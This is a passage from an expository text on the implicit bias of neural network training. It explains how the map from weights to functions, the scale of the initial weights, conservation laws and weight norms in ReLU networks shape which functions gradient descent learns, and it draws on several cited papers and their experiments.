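Yun and colleagues generalise in another direction, to every linear network that becomes diagonal after some fixed change of axes. The new axes could be positions or Fourier frequencies, for example. They suggest that if one expects the right solution to have few nonzero coefficients after some linear transform, one can build a network whose layers are diagonal in that transform, and training will favour such solutions.

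Group-convolutional networks extend convolution, which treats all shifts of the input alike, to other sets of transformations, such as the eight rotations and reflections of a square. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) analyses the linear versions of these networks. If the order of two transformations never matters, as with shifts, a suitable Fourier transform again makes every layer diagonal. Order does matter when rotating and reflecting a square, and in such cases the transform leaves small matrices in place of some of the single numbers on the diagonal. The preference is then for Fourier matrices of low rank, through the same 2/L formula applied to their singular values, and the theorem again guarantees only a stationary point. In an experiment with the symmetries of the square, the formula's value fell during training towards the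 lowest that any interpolating solution could have, but it did not do so in fully connected or ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task.

*On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) objects that the networks in this analysis do not respect the symmetry, so the result cannot explain why symmetric networks generalise better. The objection is correct about the networks, because their last layer is fully connected. Lawrence and colleagues explain that it is fully connected because a linear function whose output stays the same under every transformation in the group can only return a multiple of the average input, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Networks that respect a symmetry compute fewer functions, and the 2023 paper cites a proof by Elesedy and Zaidi that this restriction strictly improves generalisation in linear regression with a symmetric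 target. That benefit comes from a smaller class of functions, as in the classical account. A practical symmetric network can gain from the restriction and also have a different representation cost for the functions that remain, but the linear theorems isolate only the effect of the cost.

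## How does the map from weights to functions shape the path of gradient descent?

Representation cost describes the result of searching for small weights, but gradient descent without a penalty instead follows the slope of the loss from its starting point and stops once the network fits the data. The function it reaches therefore depends on its route. The map F also shapes this route, because it determines how a small change in the weights changes the function.

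### A metric on functions

Take a model that is linear in its input, with coefficients β = F(w), and write L(β) for the loss as a function of the coefficients. Let J be the Jacobian of F, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of βᵢ with respect to the weight wⱼ. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights follows ẇ = −Jᵀ∇L(β), where the dot stands for the rate of change over training time. The coefficients then change at the rate β̇ = Jẇ, and so

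β̇ = −J Jᵀ ∇L(β).

In a plain linear model, the Jacobian J of the coefficients with respect to the weights is the identity matrix, so the coefficients follow the negative gradient of the loss. Other architectures multiply this gradient by a different matrix JJᵀ. Suppose that JJᵀ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error on the input (1, 2) then pushes the network's coefficients in the direction (1, 8), while the same error pushes those of the plain model in the direction (1, 2).

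A metric is a rule for measuring the length of small steps, and it can vary from place to place. Steepest descent goes in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given length of step, so the direction depends on how one measures length. To change the coefficients by a small δβ, the weights have to move by some δw with Jδw = δβ. The shortest such move has squared length

δβᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹δβ,

as long as JJᵀ has an inverse. Gradient flow on the weights is steepest descent on the coefficients, with this formula as the measure of length. The metric is a local counterpart of the representation cost. The representation cost is the squared distance from zero weights to the nearest weights that compute a function, and the metric gives the squared distance the weights must travel to alter the present function slightly. The architecture contributes J. The Euclidean length in parameter space comes from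 gradient descent, and other methods, such as natural gradient, measure steps differently.

The metric depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. If a single coefficient is the product of two weights, b = uv, then J = (v, u) and JJᵀ = u² + v². The weights (2, 2) and (4, 1) both give b = 4, but the factor multiplying the gradient is 8 for the first pair and 17 for the second. Two networks that compute the same function and train on the same data can therefore move at different speeds and, when there is more than one coefficient, in different directions.

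### The tangent kernel

The same calculation works for networks with activation functions if one follows outputs instead of coefficients. The output on an input x changes at the rate ⟨∇_w f(w, x), ẇ⟩, and ẇ is a weighted sum of the gradients at the training inputs. Therefore

ḟ(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ K_w(x, xᵢ)·ℓ′ᵢ,  K_w(x, x′) = ⟨∇_w f(w, x), ∇_w f(w, x′)⟩,

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. K_w is the tangent kernel. It is the matrix JJᵀ with one row and one column for every possible input, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. For a model with linear coefficients it equals xᵀJJᵀx′. Gerbelot and colleagues accordingly describe the training of any network as a gradient flow in function space whose metric the tangent kernel sets anew at each moment.

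If the tangent kernel stayed constant, training would be the same as fitting a linear model whose features are the initial gradients ∇_w f(w₀, x). The argument for the plain linear model would then apply with these features in place of the inputs, so gradient descent would end at the interpolating solution nearest to the initial function, in a norm that the kernel defines. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) calls training in which the kernel hardly changes the kernel regime. In the contrasting rich, or feature-learning, regime, the kernel adapts to the data.

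Woodworth and colleagues build on a result by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach. If one multiplies the initial weights of a homogeneous network by α, training approaches the kernel regime as α grows, whatever the network's width, under some technical conditions. When the output scales with the L-th power of the weights, the initial gradients are of order α^(L−1), so the weights need to move only by about 1/α^(L−1) to change the output by a fixed amount. This is a fraction 1/α^L of their size, so the gradients barely change. The argument requires an initial output of zero, since otherwise that output would grow with α as well. One can ensure this by giving every unit a twin whose contribution has the opposite sign.

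### A network that one can solve

Woodworth and colleagues worked out the whole transition between the regimes for the network

β = w₊² − w₋²,

where the squares apply to each coordinate separately. This is a diagonal network of depth two in another form. In a diagonal network each coefficient is the product of an input weight and an output weight, and if the two start with equal size they remain equal in size, so the square of one weight can represent both. The second set of weights, w₋, makes negative coefficients possible. It also lets the network start from β = 0 with nonzero weights, by setting w₊ = w₋ = α in every coordinate. If all the weights were zero, the gradient would be zero as well and training would never begin.

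Consider one coordinate, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to its coefficient. Gradient flow gives

ẇ₊ = −2g·w₊,  ẇ₋ = 2g·w₋.

One weight always grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product keeps its initial value, w₊w₋ = α². The Jacobian has the entries 2w₊ and −2w₋, so JJᵀ = 4(w₊² + w₋²), and the conserved product makes it possible to express this sum through β:

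(w₊² + w₋²)² = (w₊² − w₋²)² + 4w₊²w₋² = β² + 4α⁴.

The weights drop out of the equation, which becomes, in each coordinate,

β̇ = −4√(β² + 4α⁴) ∇L(β).

For large α, the factor is close to the constant 8α², and the coefficients move as they would in a plain linear model. For small α, the factor is close to 4|β| unless β is nearly zero, so a coefficient changes at a rate proportional to its size. Under the same gradient, a coefficient of 1 moves 5,000 times as fast as a coefficient of zero when α = 0.01, but only 12 per cent faster when α = 1.

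One can also find the endpoint exactly. The ratio β̇/√(β² + 4α⁴) is the rate of change of arcsinh(β/2α²), where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. This transformed coefficient therefore changes at the rate −4∇L(β), and ∇L(β) is a weighted sum of the training inputs. In the plain linear model the coefficients themselves stayed in the span of the inputs. Here the transformed coefficients do, so that

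βᵢ = 2α² sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ)

for some vector ν of n numbers. Now define

Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²),  q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The derivative of Q_α with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), so ∇Q_α(β) = Xᵀν at the end of training. Any other interpolating solution β′ satisfies X(β′ − β) = 0, so ⟨∇Q_α(β), β′ − β⟩ = 0. Because Q_α is convex, this implies that Q_α(β′) ≥ Q_α(β). Therefore, if gradient flow reaches an interpolating solution, it is the one with the smallest Q_α.

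Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, and for large |z| it grows like |z|·log|z|. When α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small and Q_α is nearly proportional to the sum of squares, so training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. When α is small, Q_α is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values, which is also the representation cost of a two-layer diagonal network. Minimizing the weight norm therefore predicts the outcome of training in this network only when training starts near zero.

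The table shows the transition for a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. Here ν is one number u, chosen to fit the target, and the solution is βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢu). The last column gives a ratio of tangent kernel values at the end of training, which is how much a small training step would raise the output on the new input (1, 0) for each unit it raised the output on (1, 2). At the start of training, this ratio is 0.2 for every α.

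| Initial weights α | Learned coefficients β | Effect on (1, 0), end of training |
|---|---|---|
| limit of large α (minimum ℓ2) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.0025 |
| limit of small α (minimum ℓ1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

At α = 1 the kernel hardly changes. At α = 0.01 training nearly disconnects the first input from the second. This is a simple form of feature learning, in which the network learns to use one input. The table also qualifies the ranking by Gerbelot and colleagues, who put initialisation among the least important influences on the bias. With large initial weights, the diagonal network ends at (0.4, 0.8), the function that minimises the weight norm in a fully connected network. Here the scale of the initial weights matters as much as the difference between the two architectures.

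The relative sizes of the initial weights also influence the solution. If the weights for coordinate i start at αw₀ᵢ, then for large α training minimises Σᵢβᵢ²/w₀ᵢ², which favours coordinates that started with larger weights. This influence fades as α approaches zero, and the solution approaches the minimum ℓ1 solution for any nonzero values of w₀ᵢ.

### How small is small?

In the example, the first coefficient is roughly equal to α once α is small, but convergence to the ℓ1 solution is often much slower. If the training input is (1.8, 2) instead of (1, 2), the minimum ℓ1 solution is still (0, 1), but α = 0.01 gives about (0.30, 0.73), and reducing the first coefficient to 0.01 would require an α of around 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that an α that grows polynomially with the desired accuracy is enough to approximate the ℓ2 solution, but that for some problems α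 must be exponentially small to approximate the ℓ1 solution. They suggest this is one reason the rich limit has been difficult to show clearly in experiments.

The difference matters for prediction when only a few inputs are relevant. Gerbelot and colleagues describe a regression problem with 1,000 coefficients, of which 5 are nonzero, and 100 noisy training examples. Gradient descent fits the examples whether α is large or small. With large α, the solution has close to the minimum ℓ2 norm and a high error on new data. With small α, it has close to the minimum ℓ1 norm and a low error. The errors differ because, with random Gaussian inputs, the number of examples needed for the minimum ℓ1 solution is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients times the logarithm of the dimension, while the number needed for the minimum ℓ2 solution is proportional to the dimension itself, which is 1,000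 here.

Reaching the exact ℓ1 solution is rarely necessary. Woodworth and colleagues measured the largest α that still gave a low error on new data. This α was extremely small when there were barely enough examples for the ℓ1 solution, but it rose quickly with a few more examples. Small initial weights also slow training, because it starts close to a saddle point of the loss at zero weights, where the gradient vanishes. Woodworth and colleagues therefore expect the best results from an α just small enough to leave the kernel regime.

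Their experiments with ordinary networks agree with this. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, multiplying the standard initial weights by α and tuning the step size separately for each α. All the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% of a network in which they trained only the output layer. The difference of one percentage point is small, but it means that the networks with large initial weights made 70% more test errors. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In both cases the standard initialisation, α = 1, lay just outside the kernel regime.

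### Width

A wide network can enter the kernel regime without large individual weights. Take a fully connected linear network with one output and r hidden units. Let V be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per input, and u the vector of output weights, so that β = Vu. Differentiating gives

JJᵀ = ‖u‖²·I + VVᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. If the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance α², then for large r both terms are close to rα²·I, while the entries of β are only of order α²√r. With 10,000 hidden units and α² = 0.001, JJᵀ is about 20·I, although the coefficients start at around 0.1. The large number of units makes the metric nearly constant and nearly Euclidean, so the network trains almost like a plain linear model.

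Woodworth and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for matrix completion, in which a network UVᵀ must reproduce some entries of a matrix and fill in the rest. They revealed 60 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one and varied both α and the width k. The behaviour changed at about α²k = 1. Well below this value, training found a matrix with nearly the smallest possible sum of singular values, which is the representation cost of such a network. In this problem, that solution filled in the missing entries correctly. Well above this value, the missing entries stayed at their initial values. There, JJᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, so a step that corrects one entry has almost no effect on any other.

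Width and initialisation scale therefore act together. Widening a network while keeping the variance of its weights fixed moves it towards the kernel regime, so researchers comparing architectures of different widths have to adjust the initial weights to isolate the effect of how the units are connected.

### When one penalty describes the whole path

The penalty Q_α made the diagonal network's path easy to analyse. Such a penalty exists whenever gradient flow on the weights amounts to mirror descent on the function. Mirror descent is an optimisation method that uses a strictly convex function R, the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇R(β) instead of β:

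∇R(βₜ₊₁) = ∇R(βₜ) − η∇L(βₜ).

With R(β) = ½‖β‖² this is ordinary gradient descent. In the limit of small steps, the gradient ∇R(β) moves at the rate −∇L(β), and therefore

β̇ = −(∇²R(β))⁻¹∇L(β),

where ∇²R is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Mirror flow is thus steepest descent in a metric that is the Hessian of some function. For the network β = w₊² − w₋² the potential is Q_α/4. The argument that identified the endpoint there works for every potential. If the loss depends only on the predictions for the training inputs and the flow reaches an interpolating solution, that solution minimises

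R(β) − R(β₀) − ⟨∇R(β₀), β − β₀⟩

among all of them, where β₀ is the starting point. When training starts where ∇R is zero, this amounts to minimising R itself.

A metric can be the Hessian of a function only if the derivative of its (i, j) entry with respect to βₖ equals the derivative of its (k, j) entry with respect to βᵢ, because third derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. A diagonal metric whose i-th diagonal entry depends only on βᵢ always meets this condition, but metrics in general don't.

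Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a condition on F itself. Imagine pushing one coefficient upwards for a while, by letting the weights follow the gradient of that coefficient, and then pushing another. The parametrisation is commuting if the weights end in the same place when one reverses the order. In formulas, this means that

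∇²Fⱼ∇Fᵢ − ∇²Fᵢ∇Fⱼ = 0

for every pair of coefficients i and j. For a commuting parametrisation, the final weights depend only on the total push that each coefficient has received, and not on the history. Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow is then a mirror flow, if J has full rank and the flows satisfy a technical condition. The potential depends on F and the initial weights but not on the loss, so one penalty covers every data set. Diagonal networks commute because no two coefficients share a weight.

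Fully connected networks don't commute, even with a single hidden unit. Let β = (uv₁, uv₂), starting from u = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0. Pushing the first coefficient for one unit of time and then the second gives β ≈ (2.80, 4.32), and the reverse order gives (4.32, 2.80). The first push enlarges the shared weight u, which makes the coefficient pushed second grow faster. Under a mirror flow, equal total pushes would have produced equal values of ∇R(β), and so the same β. Li and colleagues also prove that no potential can describe gradient flow for the matrix factorisation UUᵀ for all initial weights and all losses, if the loss may switch during training.

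There can sometimes be a penalty on the endpoint even when the metric isn't a Hessian. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, note that researchers have sometimes converted such a metric into a Hessian, and that the implicit bias has an explicit formula for two-layer networks with one hidden unit. They knew of no such formula for linear networks with more hidden units, and they write that requiring a Hessian always seems to be a strong constraint.

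Conversely, Li and colleagues show that every mirror flow is the gradient flow of some commuting parametrisation, so a designer could in principle build almost any convex preference into the map from weights to functions. The proof relies on Nash's embedding theorem, which guarantees that a suitable smooth map exists but does not produce a network of layers and connections. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that wiring alone can produce only certain ℓp preferences.

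### Quantities that training conserves

The product w₊w₋ is what Marcotte and colleagues call a conservation law, a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every data set. Its gradient must be perpendicular to the gradient of every coefficient. For b = uv, gradient flow moves (u, v) along a multiple of (v, u), the gradient of b. The gradient of u² − v² is (2u, −2v), which is perpendicular to (v, u), so u² − v² never changes. The law for w₊w₋ is the same one in other coordinates, because if u = w₊ + w₋ and v = w₊ − w₋, then uv = w₊² − w₋² and u² − v² = 4w₊w₋.

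Conservation laws reflect the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. As a result, the sum of squared outgoing weights minus the sum of squared incoming weights stays constant for each hidden unit. In a linear network, the hidden units can also be mixed with each other, which gives further laws. For the two-layer product UVᵀ, the whole matrix UᵀU − VᵀV stays constant. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) proved in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* that fully connected ReLU networks with at least two units in every layer have one independent law per hidden unit and no others, as long as at most one weight is zero. They also list laws for attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information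 from different positions in a text.

Because of these laws, the initial weights continue to influence training however long it lasts. A network that starts with large outgoing and small incoming weights keeps that difference, so its metric continues to differ from a balanced network's. The laws hold exactly only for infinitely small steps. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies w₊w₋ by 1 − 4η²g², so steps of ordinary size slowly shrink the product and move the network a little towards the rich regime. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the definition of conservation laws to training with momentum and to flows based on a non-Euclidean measure of distance in parameter space.

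### Can one forget the weights?

If enough quantities stay constant, they may determine the metric from the function alone. For b = uv, let λ = u² − v². Then

JJᵀ = u² + v² = √(λ² + 4b²).

The weights (2, 2) have λ = 0, and (4, 1) have λ = 15, which gives the factors 8 and 17 at b = 4, as before. Once λ is known, one can follow b through training without tracking u and v. Marcotte and colleagues asked in 2025 when such a description exists, that is, when a single formula for JJᵀ, fixed by the initial weights, holds along the path for every loss.

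For ReLU networks they obtained a positive answer using path products, which are the products of the weights along each path from input to output. As long as the same units remain active on each training input, these products determine the network's outputs on those inputs. If no initial weight is zero, the path products and the conserved quantities together determine all the weights near initialization, and therefore the metric. The result covers networks of any depth, including those with skip connections. But different sets of path products can compute the same function, so the result removes only part of the redundancy.

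For linear networks one would like to follow the coefficient matrix Z = UVᵀ itself. This works if UᵀU − VᵀV = 0 at the start, a condition called balancedness. The flow is then

Ż = −√(ZZᵀ)∇L(Z) − ∇L(Z)√(ZᵀZ),

so the directions in which Z already has large singular values move fastest, much as large coefficients do in a diagonal network with small α. Marcotte and colleagues extended the result to initial weights for which UᵀU − VᵀV is any multiple of the identity. When there are no more hidden units than the larger of the numbers of inputs and outputs, and both weight matrices have full rank, they also proved that no other starting point allows such a description, under a slightly stronger definition that admits losses with kinks.

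The case of wider networks was open until Tao (2026) settled most of it in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*. If a two-layer linear network has more hidden units than either inputs or outputs, and its initial weights are drawn from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability one the function does not determine the metric along the path. The only exception is a network with one input and one output. The theorem applies even to a fully connected network with a single output, whose representation cost depends only on ‖β‖₂. Predicting the course of training from such a start requires tracking UUᵀ and VVᵀ as well as the product UVᵀ. Woodworth and colleagues point out that the three together determine the flow.

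Tao's theorem covers only exact descriptions that work for every loss. Tao notes that it doesn't rule out approximate descriptions, or simplifications under a particular loss. An approximate description works for very wide networks with random initial weights. The function doesn't determine their metric exactly, but the metric stays so close to a multiple of the identity that the difference hardly affects training. The hidden matrices matter more in networks of moderate width or with small initial weights, where the metric changes substantially as the network learns.

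## What does a small weight norm mean in a ReLU network?

A ReLU network, unlike a linear network, can compute functions that bend. The smallest weight norm that lets the network compute such a function depends on how sharply the function bends, in how many directions, and sometimes where.

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ·max(0, ⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ) + c,

where wₖ holds the incoming weights of unit k and aₖ is its outgoing weight. The biases bₖ and c shift the unit's threshold and the final output. Most work on these networks leaves the biases out of the norm. It also divides the squared norm by the number of layers, so the costs that follow are half the squared norm for two layers of weights and a third for three. The division has no effect on how one architecture ranks functions, but leaving out the biases does.

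### From squared weights to absolute values

For each unit, the inequality of means gives

½(aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) ≥ |aₖ|·‖wₖ‖,

with equality when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. Rescaling a unit's incoming weights and bias against its outgoing weight makes the lengths equal without changing the function, so the cost comes to Σₖ|aₖ|·‖wₖ‖. If one instead rescales all the incoming weights to length 1, the same quantity becomes Σₖ|aₖ|.

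This is the ℓ1 penalty of the two-layer diagonal network, with hidden units in place of inputs. Weight decay on a wide ReLU network therefore amounts to choosing units from an infinite set, with one unit for each direction and threshold, while penalizing the sum of their absolute coefficients. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) note in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that some minimum-norm solution for n training examples uses at most n + 1 units. Adding units beyond that width can't lower the minimum norm, so the explanation that Neyshabur and colleagues proposed for the benefit of extra units can apply only up to that point.

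No finite ReLU network computes a smooth curve exactly. Savarese and colleagues define the norm of such a curve as the limit of the smallest weight norm needed to approximate it, as the approximation improves. The number of units then grows without limit, but the weight norm often stays bounded.

### One input

For functions of a single input, Savarese and colleagues found an exact formula:

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

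The integral is the total change in the slope of f, counting increases and decreases alike. Each kink contributes the size of its jump in slope. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and the far right.

The formula has a short derivation. With incoming weights of ±1, only two units can bend at a given position t: max(0, x − t), which is flat to the left of t, and max(0, t − x), which is flat to the right. Let p and q be their outgoing weights. Each raises the slope at t by its outgoing weight, so p + q must equal the change in slope there. At the far right only the units max(0, x − t) are active, and the slope is Σp. At the far left the slope is −Σq. Hence

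f′(−∞) + f′(+∞) = Σp − Σq.

The sum Σ|p| + Σ|q| is at least Σ|p + q|, which is the total change in slope, and at least |Σp − Σq|. These are the two terms in the formula, so the sum is at least the larger of them.

A network can also reach this bound. Dividing the slope change at a kink between its two units doesn't increase the norm as long as both shares have the same sign. Varying the division can give Σp − Σq any value between −∫|f″| and ∫|f″|. If f requires a value outside this range, the pair r·max(0, x) − r·max(0, −x) = rx supplies the missing slope. The pair adds 2|r| to the norm and changes Σp − Σq by 2r, so the total norm is exactly |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

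| Function | Total change in slope | Size of the sum of end slopes | Cost | Cheapest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | a single unit |
| The line x | 0 | 2 | 2 | max(0, x) − max(0, −x) |
| Hat with slopes 0, 1, −1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | max(0, x+1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x−1) |

The straight line has twice the weight penalty of the single bend because the network has no linear unit and must build the line from two ReLUs. Adding an unpenalised connection directly from the input to the output would reduce the line's penalty to zero without changing the penalty for the bend or the hat. A smooth bump can have a smaller penalty than the hat. The slope of exp(−x²/2) rises to 0.61, falls to −0.61 and returns to zero, so the bump's penalty is about 2.43, even though representing it exactly would take infinitely many units.

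Joining neighbouring data points with straight segments always gives a fit with the smallest possible norm, but usually not the only one. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The straight segments have kinks at 1 and 2, each raising the slope by 1, for a norm of 2. The function 2·max(0, x − 1.5) passes through the same points with one kink and also has a norm of 2. So does any curve through the points whose slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling. At x = 1.5 the segments give 0.5 and the single unit gives 0, and the norm does not favour either. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points. Both networks fitted the points with the minimum norm of 4.35, but they computed different functions.

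### Counting the biases

Adding the biases to the penalty doesn't alter which functions the network can compute. It does alter which of them are cheap. A unit a·max(0, wx + b) bends at t = −b/w and changes the slope there by |a|·|w|. If b counts towards the norm, the inequality of means gives the unit a cost of

|a|·√(w² + b²) = |a|·|w|·√(1 + t²).

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that if the norm includes the biases and the network has an unpenalised straight-line term, the smallest norm needed to represent a function f is ∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx. A bend of a given size therefore adds more to the norm the further it lies from zero.

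The extra factor breaks the tie between the two fits above in favour of the single kink, which has a penalty of 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61, compared with √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the segments with kinks at 1 and 2. More generally, two bends of the same sign between neighbouring data points can be merged into one bend at their average position without changing the function at the data points. The merged bend has a smaller penalty because √(1 + x²) is strictly convex. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the fit with the smallest penalty is always unique. It also has the fewest possible kinks, unless the data contain six or more consecutive points along which the straight segments keep turning the same way. Data from a quadratic function can contain such points, and Boursier and Flammarion give a counterexample in which the fit with the smallest penalty has more kinks than necessary.

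Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200 hidden units with weight decay of strength 10⁻³. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left them out, the units bent at scattered positions, and the function had a nearly smooth turn and an additional kink. The difference disappeared when training started from small weights, and both versions gave few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent, which treats biases like any other weights. They write that it remains unclear whether having fewer kinks improves prediction.

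Penalising the biases makes a function's total penalty depend on where the zero of the input scale is. The hat function has a penalty of 4.83 when it is centred at 0 and about 40.2 when it is centred at 10. Without the bias term, the penalty is 4 in both places. Even subtracting the mean from the inputs can therefore change which function has the smallest penalty.

### Several inputs

With a single input, f″ at a point gives the total weight of the units that bend there. With several inputs, each unit bends along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Infinitely many of these hyperplanes can pass through one point, and the second derivatives there give only a sum over all of them. To find the smallest weight norm that can represent f, one has to recover the weight on each hyperplane from these sums.

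Medical scanners solve a closely related problem. A CT scanner measures the total density of the body along many lines, and a computer works out the density at each point. The Radon transform describes the measurement. It takes a function and returns its integral over every hyperplane. The dual transform goes the other way and adds up, for each point, the values on all hyperplanes through it. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, noticed that the Laplacian of f, the sum of its second derivatives in each input, is the dual Radon transform of the weights on the creases. Inverting the transform recovers the weights, and their total absolute value is the cost. For an odd number d of inputs and a smooth function that fades out at a distance, this gives

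R(f) = γ ∫∫ |∂ₜ^(d+1) S(v, t)| dv dt,  γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)),

where S(v, t) is the integral of f over the hyperplane at distance t from the origin perpendicular to the unit vector v. In other words, one cuts the function into parallel slices, differentiates the slice totals d + 1 times as the slice moves, and adds up the absolute values over all positions and directions. With one input a slice is a single point, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

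The formula assumes that the network has a free linear term. Without it, the formula needs a correction that depends on the function's slope at infinity. Ongie and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this correction but give no simple formula for it. The function |x| + x equals 2·max(0, x) and has a representation cost of 2. With two inputs, |x₁| + x₂ has a representation cost of 4, because units that bend along x₁ can't supply a slope along x₂.

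Squeezing a function into a region ε times as wide, at the same height, multiplies the weight norm needed to represent it by 1/ε. Fitting each training point with its own narrow spike therefore requires a large norm, which is desirable in a learning method. As the number of inputs grows, functions must also be smoother for this norm to stay finite. For example, the bump (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the origin and the function is zero beyond r = 1, needs a norm of about 46 with three inputs but an infinite norm with five.

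Some piecewise linear functions also require an unbounded weight norm with one hidden layer, even though every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is an example, because its creases end at corners, whereas the crease of a unit in the first hidden layer is an infinite line. A network with one hidden layer can approximate the pyramid over ever larger regions, but only if its weight norm grows without limit. With two hidden layers, a squared norm of about 7.6 is enough. Four units in the first layer compute the two absolute values, and one unit in the second computes the pyramid from them. The universal approximation theorem doesn't capture this difference, because it places no limit on the weights.

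Ongie and colleagues also show that no kernel has this cost as its norm. A wide network in the kernel regime is therefore biased towards different functions than a network of the same architecture that minimises its weight norm. Parhi and Nowak proved that data-fitting problems with a penalty of this type have finite-width solutions, as Parkinson, Ongie and Willett report in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2025).

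### Adding linear layers

Suppose one replaces the matrix W of incoming weights by a product W_{L−1}⋯W₁ of several matrices, with no activation function between them. The network can compute exactly the same functions as before, since the product is again a matrix. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, asked how this affects the cost. The formula for deep linear networks with several outputs gives the smallest squared norm for the product, and therefore

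R_L(f) = min (1/L)·[ ‖a‖² + (L−1)·Σᵢσᵢ(W)^(2/(L−1)) ],

where the σᵢ(W) are the singular values of W and the minimum runs over all two-layer networks that compute f.

With one input, W is a single column with only one singular value, so the cost is R₂(f)^(2/L), which ranks functions in the same order as the two-layer cost. With several inputs, the number of nonzero singular values equals the number of independent input directions to which the units respond, and adding layers favours functions with fewer of these directions. For example, |x₁| varies along one direction and max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) varies along two, but both have a cost of 2 in a two-layer network. Adding layers leaves the second function's cost at 2 and lowers the cost of |x₁| to 2^(2/L), which is 1.59 with one added layer and 1.17 with seven.

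The change can reverse the ranking of two fits by weight norm. Parkinson and colleagues analyse a family of three-example data sets. One member has target 0 at the origin and target 1 at (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, 0.28). The two-layer fit with the smallest weight norm has one ReLU unit pointing toward each example with target 1. Another fit is a multiple of |x₁| and ignores the second input.

| Function | Cost, two layers | Cost, one added linear layer | Output on the new input (0, 1) |
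|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 0.96x₁ + 0.28x₂) + max(0, −0.96x₁ + 0.28x₂) | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0.56 |
| Absolute value of x₁, divided by 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.63 | 0 |

Aligned units no longer point straight at the examples, so they respond less strongly and need larger outgoing weights. Ongie and Willett found cases in which this outweighs the benefit of alignment. For one set of examples on two rays from the origin, the aligned fit had a smaller weight norm than the unaligned one in a three-layer network when the angle between the rays was 0.55π, but not when it was 0.52π.

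For many added layers the cost approaches a simple limit. Parkinson and colleagues define the index rank of f as the number of independent directions along which f varies. More exactly, it is the rank of the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the inputs. They prove that

R₂(f)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ rank(f)^((L−2)/L)·R₂(f)^(2/L),

and that R_L(f) tends to the index rank as L grows. A function that varies along fewer directions eventually becomes the cheaper one, however large its two-layer cost.

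Some function of a single direction fits any data set with distinct inputs. Taken literally, this limit therefore implies that the lowest-cost fit for a deep enough network depends on one direction, even when the true function depends on more. Parkinson and colleagues drew 32 examples from max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which has a two-layer cost of 2. The lowest-cost one-direction fit that they found was a wildly oscillating function with a cost of about 287.5. By the formulas above, its cost falls below that of the true function only at 17 or more layers, since 287.5^(2/L) has to be less than 2.

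Their main experiments used 20 inputs and target functions that varied along one, two or five directions. They trained on between 64 and 2,048 examples, some with noisy targets, and made each hidden layer 1,000 units wide. They used a separate validation set to choose the total depth, from three to nine layers, and the strength of weight decay. They tuned weight decay in the same way for the two-layer networks used for comparison. Networks with added linear layers needed fewer examples to reach a low test error, including on inputs from a cube twice as wide as the training region. They also varied far less along irrelevant directions, often by many orders of magnitude. With a little noise in the targets and a well-chosen depth, the number of directions with variation above 10⁻³ almost always equalled the true number. It never fell below the true number, as one would expect if the spurious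 one-direction fits have a small weight norm only at greater depth.

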